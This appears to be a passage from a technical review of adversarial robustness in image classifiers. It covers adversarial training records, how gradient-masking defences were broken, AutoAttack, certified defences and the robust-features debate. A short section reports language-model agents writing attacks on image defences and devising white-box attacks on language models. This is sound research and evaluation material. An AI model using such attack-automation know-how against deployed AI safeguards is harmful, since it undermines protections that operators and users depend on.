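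The loss of clean accuracy in robust models has shrunk over time. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. This suggests that much of the early loss came from small networks and too little data, though it does not refute the argument that some conflict between accuracy and robustness is inherent.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

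Adversarial training is still the basis of the best results. More training data accounts for much of the progress since 2017, and recent methods generate it with image models. In 2023 a network trained with 50 million generated images reached 70.69% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 real training images.

The highest confirmed robust accuracy in RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 73.71%, from a network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The network's clean accuracy is 93.68%. The 75.28% that Bunzel reports for the most robust model is an overestimate. That model is the same network with MeanSparse, an added step that suppresses small variations in its internal features. An attack adapted to MeanSparse reduced the model's robust accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's.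 MeanSparse raised another network's robust accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08% under the standard attacks, but the adapted attack lowered it to 68.94%.

RobustBench has no CIFAR-10 entries from after 2024, so it misses at least one better result. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and learns how the patches relate to one another. Earlier transformers trained for robustness on small datasets had done worse than the usual convolutional networks, which Wu and colleagues attribute to a lack of data. A smaller version of their network had 57% accuracy under PGD when they trained it on real images alone, and 74% when they used nine generated images for every real one.

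Their clean accuracy is slightly higher than that of the undefended network in Mądry and colleagues' 2017 experiments, though undefended networks have also improved since then. Wu and colleagues also varied β in TRADES. As β rose from 2 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1%, as expected, but robust accuracy peaked at 3 and then fell slightly. Raising β therefore trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy only within a limited range.

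On ImageNet, the best model in Bunzel's survey has a robust accuracy of 62.12% at 4/255 and a clean accuracy of 78.80%. This model also uses MeanSparse, and the survey relies only on the standard attacks, so the true robust accuracy may be a few points lower, as it was for CIFAR-10.

More recent work modifies parts of adversarial training instead of replacing it. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied how sharply a network's activation function bends. Robust accuracy was highest at moderate curvature, with three training methods and on both CIFAR datasets. They trained each setting only once, so small differences could be due to chance, but the same range was best throughout.

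### How far scaling could go

Bartoldson and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, asked whether larger networks and more data would eventually solve the CIFAR-10 problem. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants to estimate. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains. Both B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones.

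The formula was useful in the short run. It implied that earlier record-holding networks had been too large for the amount of training data they used. A network with less than a third as many weights as the previous best, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, was about a percentage point more robust. Applying the same approach with more computation produced the record of 73.71%.

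According to the formula, robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect generated images. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. The record network took a little over 10²¹ operations. This forecast is uncertain because it extends so far beyond the data, and it assumes that nobody improves the training method or the network design.

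To find out why accuracy should have a ceiling, the researchers examined the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three team members labelled them, as did GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that can read images. On average, the people got about 64% right, well below their accuracy on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would also have recognised every image the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

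Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because they no longer clearly showed an object of the original class. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. For example, the attack had altered an image of a horse so much that people no longer saw a horse. Such an image is not an adversarial example by the usual definition, which requires that a person would still classify it correctly. Attacks on robust networks seem especially likely to produce such images.

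Three members of the research team are a small and unrepresentative sample. The comparison also favours people, because the attack targeted the network. Nobody can compute the input gradient of a person, but an attack designed for human vision might well have fooled the team more often. The match between the team's accuracy and the ceiling may therefore be partly a coincidence.

The finding that some attacked images are invalid is more secure, but these images account for only a small part of the network's shortfall. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. The gap between the two remains about 17 points.

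## Nine defences tested in 2018, and how defences are evaluated since

By 2018 most researchers who proposed a defence tested it with an iterative attack such as PGD, and many reported that their networks held up. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) checked such claims in the defence papers accepted for ICLR 2018 (the International Conference on Learning Representations), one of the field's main conferences. They left out two papers that included proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. The other nine papers claimed robustness to white-box attacks, although the designers of one method, which detects adversarial examples, said they had not intended it as a defence.

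Seven of the nine defences relied on gradient masking. Like defensive distillation, they made the gradient useless for finding adversarial examples but did not remove the examples themselves. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, staying within the perturbation budget each defence's designers had chosen.

The table gives accuracy under their attacks, without the extra adversarial training that some designers added. Attack budgets differ between rows, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences.

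| Defence | Dataset | Problem with the gradient | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (the detector) | CIFAR-10 | shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | stochastic | 0% |
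| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | none | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | none | 15% |

### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" to mean masking that results from a defence's design, rather than masking that a network learns during training. They found three types.

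A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, often because the defence contains a non-differentiable step. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of digits that has a 1 for every level the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wanted to break the near-linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. But a small change to a pixel usually changes none of its digits, so the derivative is zero, and it is undefined where a digit flips.

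Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence. One ImageNet defence resizes each image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels square, then pads it at random to 331. A perturbation computed for one size and position may fail at another. The designers tested the defence with an attack computed over a small set of fixed resizing and padding patterns, which left the network with 32.8% accuracy. They considered an attack over many more patterns computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero by averaging the gradient over random patterns, a method called expectation over transformation. They counted an image as fooling the network only if the network got it wrong ten times out of ten.

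Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a long computation before it classifies the input. PixelDefend uses a generative model to replace each image with a more probable one nearby, to try to remove the perturbation. Backpropagating through this is like backpropagating through an extremely deep network, where the gradient can shrink to nothing or grow out of control. PixelDefend's designers had reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and thought it impractical to attack the complete system.

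### Recovering a gradient

For steps without a usable derivative, Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation. The attacker runs the defence unchanged to get the network's output, but swaps the awkward step for a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. Many defences clean up an image before classifying it, so the cleaned image g(x) looks much like x. The stand-in can then be the identity function, which leaves its input alone and has a derivative of 1. With f for the classifier,

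gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, taken at the point g(x).

Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the two-pixel classifier z = 10x₁ − 8x₂ − 1.5. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so plain FGSM finds no direction in which to change the image (0.60, 0.50). If the attacker ignores the rounding when computing the derivatives of z, they are 10 and −8, as before. A step of 0.06 gives (0.54, 0.56), which the defence rounds to (0.5, 0.6), and z falls from 0.5 to −1.3. Without the rounding, z would have fallen only to −0.58, so in this case the defence makes the attack more damaging.

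The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack often needs more steps than usual. The real defence also has to stay in the forward computation. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in there too, the attack on PixelDefend did not work at all, and the one on thermometer encoding was many times weaker.

For thermometer encoding, they replaced each digit's sudden jump with a gradual ramp. The new attack reduced the network's accuracy to 0%, compared with 50% under the designers' own iterative attack. The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy, but the attack used in training was too weak to make the network much more robust. The new attack reduced the combined network's accuracy to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training reached by itself.

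Defense-GAN, the defence that was only partly broken, replaces each digit with the closest image that a generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The actual version does not always find the closest image, and its errors disrupted these examples. They then built a second attack, which succeeded 45% of the time. The defence's remaining robustness came from its search errors.

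### Five warning signs

Designers can check for masking without inventing a new attack. Athalye and colleagues list five signs:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack should be at least as strong, so it has probably got stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, although the white-box attacker has more information.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images. Such an attacker could replace the image with any other, so accuracy should drop to zero.
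- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 tries or more, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign in its designers' own results. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained network cut its accuracy to 67%, while attacking it directly cut accuracy only to 80%. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that the list is incomplete, so a defence that shows none of these signs may still be masking its gradients.

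### Why adversarial training survived

PGD training changes only a network's weights. It adds no rounding, random draw or cleaning step that could block a gradient. Attacks on the trained network ran normally and found adversarial examples about as often as Mądry and colleagues had said they would. The researchers had also run all five checks themselves.

Cascade adversarial training trains a second network partly on iterative examples made for a first one. Its robustness claim held up because it was modest. The original paper reported only 16% accuracy against Carlini and Wagner's strong attack at a budget of 0.015, where PGD training keeps over 70%.

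Athalye and colleagues note that networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks gain only limited protection against attacks that use other norms. Still, later attacks have lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by only a few points, a much better record than any of the seven defences had.

### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests of their own

Athalye and colleagues concluded that a designer must test a defence with an adaptive attack, one built against the finished defence by someone who knows exactly how it works. If the designer then changes the defence, the attack has to change too. Researchers took this advice. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

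Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and got past every one. The attacks did not always reduce accuracy to zero, but they left most of the networks no more robust than undefended ones. The designers accepted that the attacks worked in every case but one, where nobody replied.

The k-winners-take-all defence masks gradients on purpose. In the version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, each layer keeps the largest tenth of its outputs and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch on different units and make the logits jump. Its designers tested it with transferred examples and attacks of 20 to 40 steps, and reported 50% accuracy for a network that also had adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the output around an image and saw flat stretches separated by jumps, all within a change of 0.1%. Because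 a gradient describes only one such stretch, they averaged gradients over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step, and 100 steps brought accuracy down to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone would have kept accuracy at about 40%.

Another defence is meant to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to the image and checking whether the logits change abnormally. Its designers claimed that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Ordinary PGD examples can be detected because the network is too confident about them, and Carlini–Wagner examples because they lie so close to the decision boundary that noise pushes them back over it. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for a perturbation that reproduced the logits of a natural image from another class. The detector caught only 17% of these examples, or 10% in a more elaborate version of the attack. When the attack also averaged over the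 noise, the detector caught none.

The designers of one defence seemed to Tramèr and colleagues to have done everything right, but their evaluation still overstated its robustness. The defence trains one detector for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The designers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, which doesn't always change the answer. If the correct class scores 5 and the best wrong one scores 3, adding 4 to both raises the attack's objective from 3 to 7, but the correct class still wins. Tramèr and colleagues instead maximised the difference between the scores of a chosen wrong class and its strongest rival, and repeated the attack for every wrong class. This reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%.

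Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break these defences. The designers had often tested their defence with an attack that had beaten an earlier one, without asking whether it suited theirs, or had combined more objectives than any optimiser could satisfy. Tramèr and colleagues used consistently simpler attacks. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences.

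### AutoAttack

A few weeks later, Croce and Hein (2020) automated as much of the evaluation as they could in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Their method, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as correctly classified only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four.

Two of the four use a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving, and then continues from the best image it has found. The four attacks are:

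1. **Automatic PGD with cross-entropy.** This catches networks that looked robust because someone chose a bad step size. It fails on networks with very large logits, such as distilled ones.
2. **Automatic PGD with a ratio of logits.** The loss is the gap between the correct class's logit and the largest other logit, divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, with a minus sign. For the logits 2, 1 and −1, with the first class correct, it is −1/3, and for 200, 100 and −100 it is still −1/3. Enlarging the logits therefore does not hide the gradient. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant and tries nine wrong classes.
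3. **FAB.** This looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, much as DeepFool does. It works on some networks with masked gradients.
4. **Square Attack.** This changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It needs only the network's output scores, so masking has no direct effect on it.

The next table shows why Croce and Hein wanted four different attacks. It gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 under each attack for Mądry and colleagues' network, a k-winners-take-all network, and networks that Pang and colleagues and Chan and colleagues published separately in 2020.

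| Network | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, logit ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Previously reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Pang and colleagues | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Chan and colleagues | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

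On the adversarially trained network, the three gradient attacks give nearly the same results. On the others, their results can differ by almost 90 points, so a designer who had run only the least successful attack would have greatly overestimated the defence's robustness. The logit ratio was the most dependable, never more than 12 points behind the best single attack.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. Accuracy under attack was lower than the designers had reported for all but one network, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in 8. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than that of the designers, who had used 180 restarts. In nine evaluations of randomised defences, Croce and Hein averaged gradients over 20 draws, and AutoAttack gave a lower figure than reported every time.

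### What AutoAttack misses

Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test, not a final one. The last row of the table shows that a custom attack can lower accuracy much further. AutoAttack left the k-winners-take-all network with 18.50% accuracy, while Tramèr and colleagues' custom attack left a similar network with 0.16%. An attack adapted to MeanSparse had a similar but smaller effect, which erased the defence's lead on the leaderboard.

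Some researchers now run only part of AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40 and uses a quarter of the test images, which gives accuracies about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. This is fine for comparing networks within the paper, but it matters when comparing them with leaderboard results, because many recent improvements are no larger than that difference.

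AutoAttack also tests a network at only one perturbation budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue for plotting robust accuracy against every budget, since one network may be stronger against small perturbations and another against large ones. When they varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. They replace AutoAttack with ensembles of attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation. A program builds each ensemble by repeatedly giving more computation to whichever attack improves the result most for the computation it uses, up to a limit the user sets.

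On 13 defences not used to build them, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 under the ℓ2 norm and on up to 10 under ℓ∞. The comparison probably favours the ensembles, because it scores attacks across all perturbation sizes and AutoAttack targets only one. Unlike AutoAttack, the method also measures how far an ensemble falls short of the best result from the whole pool of attacks. An attack outside the pool could still do better.

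Other work has pointed to failures of the standard tests. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of the evaluation literature, cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models, and a 2025 finding by Li and colleagues that even TRADES can mask gradients under some training settings. The review also describes a screening method that Song and colleagues proposed in 2025. It measures how well a network separates classes internally and takes about a thirtieth as long as PGD, but its designers tested it only on convolutional networks.

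Randomised defences remain the hardest to judge. Diffusion purification, which adds noise to an image and then uses an image generator to remove both the noise and the perturbation, once looked very strong. A well-known version reached 71.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack's mode for randomised networks. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025 that the robustness of such methods collapses when the attacker computes the gradient through the generator correctly and samples enough of the randomness.

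This is a reason to be cautious about a September 2026 result. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.63% accuracy in the same mode, more than any adversarially trained network has achieved in the standard mode. Its training uses no adversarial examples. The network's units behave like coupled oscillators and pull each other towards agreement, and the network first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another.

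Habibi and colleagues checked for masking with Square Attack, transferred examples and PGD of up to 100 steps. But the network starts from random states and updates them repeatedly, so stochastic and vanishing gradients are both possible. Its robustness also drops sharply when the oscillators have four dimensions instead of two, although clean accuracy rises. These concerns do not show that the figure is wrong, but the defences of 2018 and 2020 had also passed their designers' tests. An attack built by outsiders for this network would be far more informative.

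### AI agents as attackers

Language-model agents can now read a defence's code and write an attack, which makes it possible to test Tramèr and colleagues' view of automation. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) narrowed more than 600,000 papers to 211 distinct defences with public code. They could not get most of these to run in a few hours, and ended up with 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defences that a teaching course had rewritten to be easy to analyse. An agent succeeds if it cuts a network's accuracy to less than half its clean accuracy within the usual budget.

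Carlini and colleagues had the agents work in four stages: getting the defence to classify an image, making the computation differentiable, trying FGSM, and trying an iterative attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the first version of the study, completed these stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 real defences. When a gradient existed but did not help the attack, the model never found the cause, a problem that Athalye and colleagues had solved in 2018. No model beat any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software, because the models kept calling functions that this version does not have.

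In the final version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the teaching ones, while several agents together broke 37% and 87%. They warn against treating each successful attack as definitive proof that a defence fails, since they may not have run every defence with its best settings.

Those models date from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since, so 37% is probably too low for current agents. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that devised new white-box attacks on language models, which outperformed more than 30 published attacks. Agents now seem able to partly automate adaptive attacks on image defences, at least where a known technique is enough.

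### Randomised smoothing

Unlike a test with known attacks, certification covers any attack within the budget, including those nobody has invented yet. The certification method that scales best to large networks is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). It turns any classifier into a new one that makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all with the original classifier and outputs the most common label.

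If the most common label has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can change the output. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so that Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64, slightly more than the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10.

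The formula can be derived from the case of a flat decision boundary. If 90% of the noisy copies land on one side, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations of the noise from the image, a distance of 0.64. The smoothed answer changes only when the image itself crosses the boundary. The proof shows that no other shape of boundary allows a shorter successful perturbation.

The method classifies slowly, and it loses some accuracy because the network has to recognise noisy pictures. The program also has to estimate p₁ from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%. The method suits the ℓ2 norm much better than ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, and to cover these at σ = 0.5, about 99.97% of the noisy copies would need the same label.

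On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified an accuracy of 49% against perturbations shorter than 0.5. By 2022 Carlini and others had raised this to 71% by removing the noise with an image generator before classification. The guarantee covers only small perturbations. One of length 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,000 values of an ImageNet picture, changes each value by about a third of a brightness level.

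### Exact and bound-based verification

Other methods analyse the network itself and need no random noise. A unit that replaces negative numbers with zero is either on or off, so an exact verifier can search the combinations of on and off units, ruling out many at a time, until it finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. The search time can grow exponentially with the number of units. Bound-based verification is faster and calculates a range of possible values for each unit. In the two-pixel classifier, a budget of 0.02 can move the logit by at most 0.02 × (10 + 8) = 0.36, so a logit of 0.5 stays positive and the classification cannot change. In deep networks the ranges become too wide. For example, if two units always have equal values between 0 and 1, their difference is always zero, but a program that tracks only the ranges must allow for anything from −1 to 1.

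Training a network to keep these ranges narrow makes the proofs much stronger. The most robust MNIST network in Croce and Hein's study was trained this way. Its designers had proved an accuracy of at least 93.32% at a budget of 0.3, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true figure lies between the two. For CIFAR-10 at large budgets, Croce and Hein found that certified methods were not yet competitive with adversarial training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still finds no defence that combines proof, scale and practical robustness well enough for deployed systems that handle both images and text.

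The reliability of a proof also depends on the program that produces it. Talluri cites work by He and colleagues, who built a set of test cases for neural network verifiers and found bugs in three established ones.

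## A classifier trained on mislabelled adversarial images, and why the perturbations work

By 2019 researchers could attack classifiers reliably and defend them a little, but they still disagreed about why such small perturbations fool them. Experiments had already cast doubt on the linear explanation, and most rival accounts treated adversarial examples as a flaw in the model that better training might remove. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that people cannot see but that help to classify new images correctly.

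### Robust and non-robust features

Their definitions cover a problem with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the dataset. Two averages describe it:

- usefulness: the average of y · f(x)
- robust usefulness: the average of the lowest value that y · f(x + δ) can take for any δ within the budget

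A feature is useful if the first average is above zero, and robust if the second is too. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can remove or reverse its correlation with the label.

In the earlier example of shape and texture, suppose each feature is always either +1 or −1. The shape matches the label on 95% of images, so its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, with or without an attack. The texture matches on 99%, so its usefulness is 0.98. But an attacker can reverse the texture in any image, so its robust usefulness is −1. Ordinary training optimises only for accuracy, so it favours the texture.

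### Training on the wrong labels

To find out whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets whose labels look wrong to a person:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. For each training image, pick a new label t. In one version t is random. In the other it is always the next class in the list, so every cat becomes a "deer" and every dog a "frog".
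3. Run 100 steps of PGD to make the network classify the image as t, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10.
4. Store the perturbed image with the label t.
5. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

The table gives the new network's accuracy on ordinary test images. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as dogs, birds and insects. The perturbation budget for this dataset was 3.

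| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The networks also scored 55% and 44% on a newer set of test images in the same ten classes, so they had not just adapted to quirks of the usual test set.

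The most surprising result is in the last row, where every training image labelled "deer" showed a cat. A network that learned from the visible content would call real cats deer and get almost everything wrong. On CIFAR-10, the new network gave the correct label for 43.7% of test images and the next class for only 16.2%. Its training set contained no correctly labelled pictures of deer, so it must have learned to recognise deer from the perturbations.

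Ilyas and colleagues infer that the perturbations contain patterns that also occur in real deer. If the attack had exploited only quirks of the first network, the second network would have learned those quirks, which would not have helped it classify new photographs. A control experiment supports this inference. When the researchers computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network, the new network gave the correct label for only 5.8% of test images and the next class for 65.5%. Those perturbations evidently held little useful signal, so the network learned from the visible content of the images.

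They also tried to remove the non-robust features. For each original image, they adjusted the pixels of an unrelated image until a robust network's last hidden layer responded to both in much the same way, then gave the result the original's label. Ordinary training on these new images produced a CIFAR-10 network with 85.4% clean accuracy and 21.9% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. On the original images, ordinary training gave 0% robust accuracy and adversarial training gave 70.9%. Changing the data alone can therefore make a network somewhat robust, though the training method also matters a great deal.

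This account also explains transfer. Networks that learn from similar data tend to pick up the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that alters those features should fool all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-class images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This is the pattern the account had predicted, though five designs are a small sample.

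### The discussion in *Distill*

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with replies. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were sceptical at first, but both reproduced the experiment with mislabelled images, as Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) recount in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that a network can still learn from robust features in the random-label version. For example, a robust feature might be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random labels make it useless, but a perturbation towards "cat" might raise it by 0.1 and one towards "dog" might lower it by 0.1, which makes it slightly correlated with the new labels. Goh trained a linear classifier on robust features alone and got 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the random-label images, but only 6.8%, worse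 than guessing, from the next-class images, so the next-class result does not depend on this leakage. He compares the 23.5% with a total accuracy of 88%, but that figure matches the Restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%, so leakage may matter more in the random-label version than he suggests.

A second objection was that the perturbations are unnecessary. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, briefly trained a CIFAR-10 network to 63.1% accuracy and used it to relabel the training images. He kept only the 18,768 images it got wrong, unaltered. A new network trained on these errors was 49.7% accurate on the real test set. In another experiment, a network trained on pictures of clothing that a digit classifier had labelled classified handwritten digits with 91% accuracy. Wallace concluded that the mislabelled images pass on what the first network learned,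 as in distillation.

Ilyas's group replied that this restates their own hypothesis, since a network can pass on useful knowledge only if it relies on useful features. If a network labels a horse on grass a "frog", the label still links green backgrounds to frogs. The reply is persuasive, and the experiments also differ in how the labels are set. In Wallace's, the labels depend on what the first network detected in each image. In the next-class version, a fixed rule sets them, so the helpful information can only have come from the perturbations.

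Nakkiran's comment did more to limit the claim. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that fool one network and carry no useful signal. He trained ten other networks on CIFAR-10 and searched for a δ that would

minimise loss of the attacked network for t + average loss of the other ten for y,

where t is the target label and y the correct one. The second term steers the search away from patterns that the other networks would also take for the target class. The table compares this attack with ordinary PGD, both with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The last two columns describe a new network trained on images perturbed towards the next class.

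| Attack | Success on the attacked network | Success on a fresh network | New network gives correct label | New network gives next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Adversarial examples of this kind are plain bugs. They hardly transfer, and a network trained on them learns nothing about the true classes.

Nakkiran also showed that such bugs can arise even when the data have no fragile patterns. He generated all-black and all-white images with a little pixel noise and mislabelled 10% of them. A simple linear classifier can separate the two kinds under perturbations of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. When he trained a deep network until it fitted nearly every wrong label, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost all test images. When he stopped training early, the network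 was robust.

In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results and said they had never meant to rule out adversarial examples that are bugs. They claimed that fixing the bugs would not eliminate adversarial examples, because useful non-robust features would remain. This claim is weaker than the original paper's title, but the evidence supports it. They also saw Nakkiran's result as further support for their account of transfer, since the perturbations that failed to transfer were the ones from which a classifier learned nothing useful.

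Their reply that networks trained on next-class images rely more on the non-robust features than on the visible ones is less secure. This was true in their experiment, by 43.7% to 16.2%, but when Nakkiran repeated it with ordinary PGD, the networks relied more on the visible features, by 40.4% to 23.7%. The signal in the perturbations is real in both cases, but how strongly a network favours it over the visible features depends on the set-up.

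The formal definition of a useful non-robust feature also has a gap. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh combined a robust, useful feature with a non-robust, useless one. The combination meets the definition, although neither part is both useful and non-robust. Such combinations cannot explain the next-class result, because the attack would change only the useless part and leave the useful part paired with the wrong label. Goh considers finding a better definition an open problem.

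Later work has disputed how useful non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that a useful feature should help under several ways of training a network, not only when the network learns from labelled images. On the other side, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, trained face-recognition networks to use non-robust features by partly reversing adversarial training. Attackers sometimes use a network's gradients to reconstruct the faces it learned from. For one network, the share of reconstructions that a separate network could identify fell from 84% to 6.5%, and the method kept more accuracy than rival defences. We would expect this if the features classify well but mean nothing to people. However, the researchers treat vulnerability to attack as a measure of reliance on such features,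 and Nakkiran's examples show that vulnerability can have other causes.

### High-dimensional geometry

A rival account is that any classifier with a few errors must have adversarial examples, simply because its inputs have so many dimensions. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues had networks classify points by which of two concentric spheres they lay on. *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (2018) reports that, in more than 60 dimensions, an attacker could find points that a network confidently misclassified even when the network had made no errors on a huge validation set.

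Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance to the nearest error has an upper limit that depends on the error rate and not on the model. A rough calculation shows why. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is typically about 1/√n, so nearly all points lie close to any chosen equator. Suppose n is 500 and a model gets one point in a thousand wrong. The errors are furthest from the other points if they form a cap around one pole. To cover a thousandth of the sphere, the cap has to start 3.09/√500, or about 0.14, above the equator. A typical point is therefore only about 0.14 from an error, although two random points are about 1.41 apart. Cutting the error rate to one in a million would increase the distance only to 0.21.

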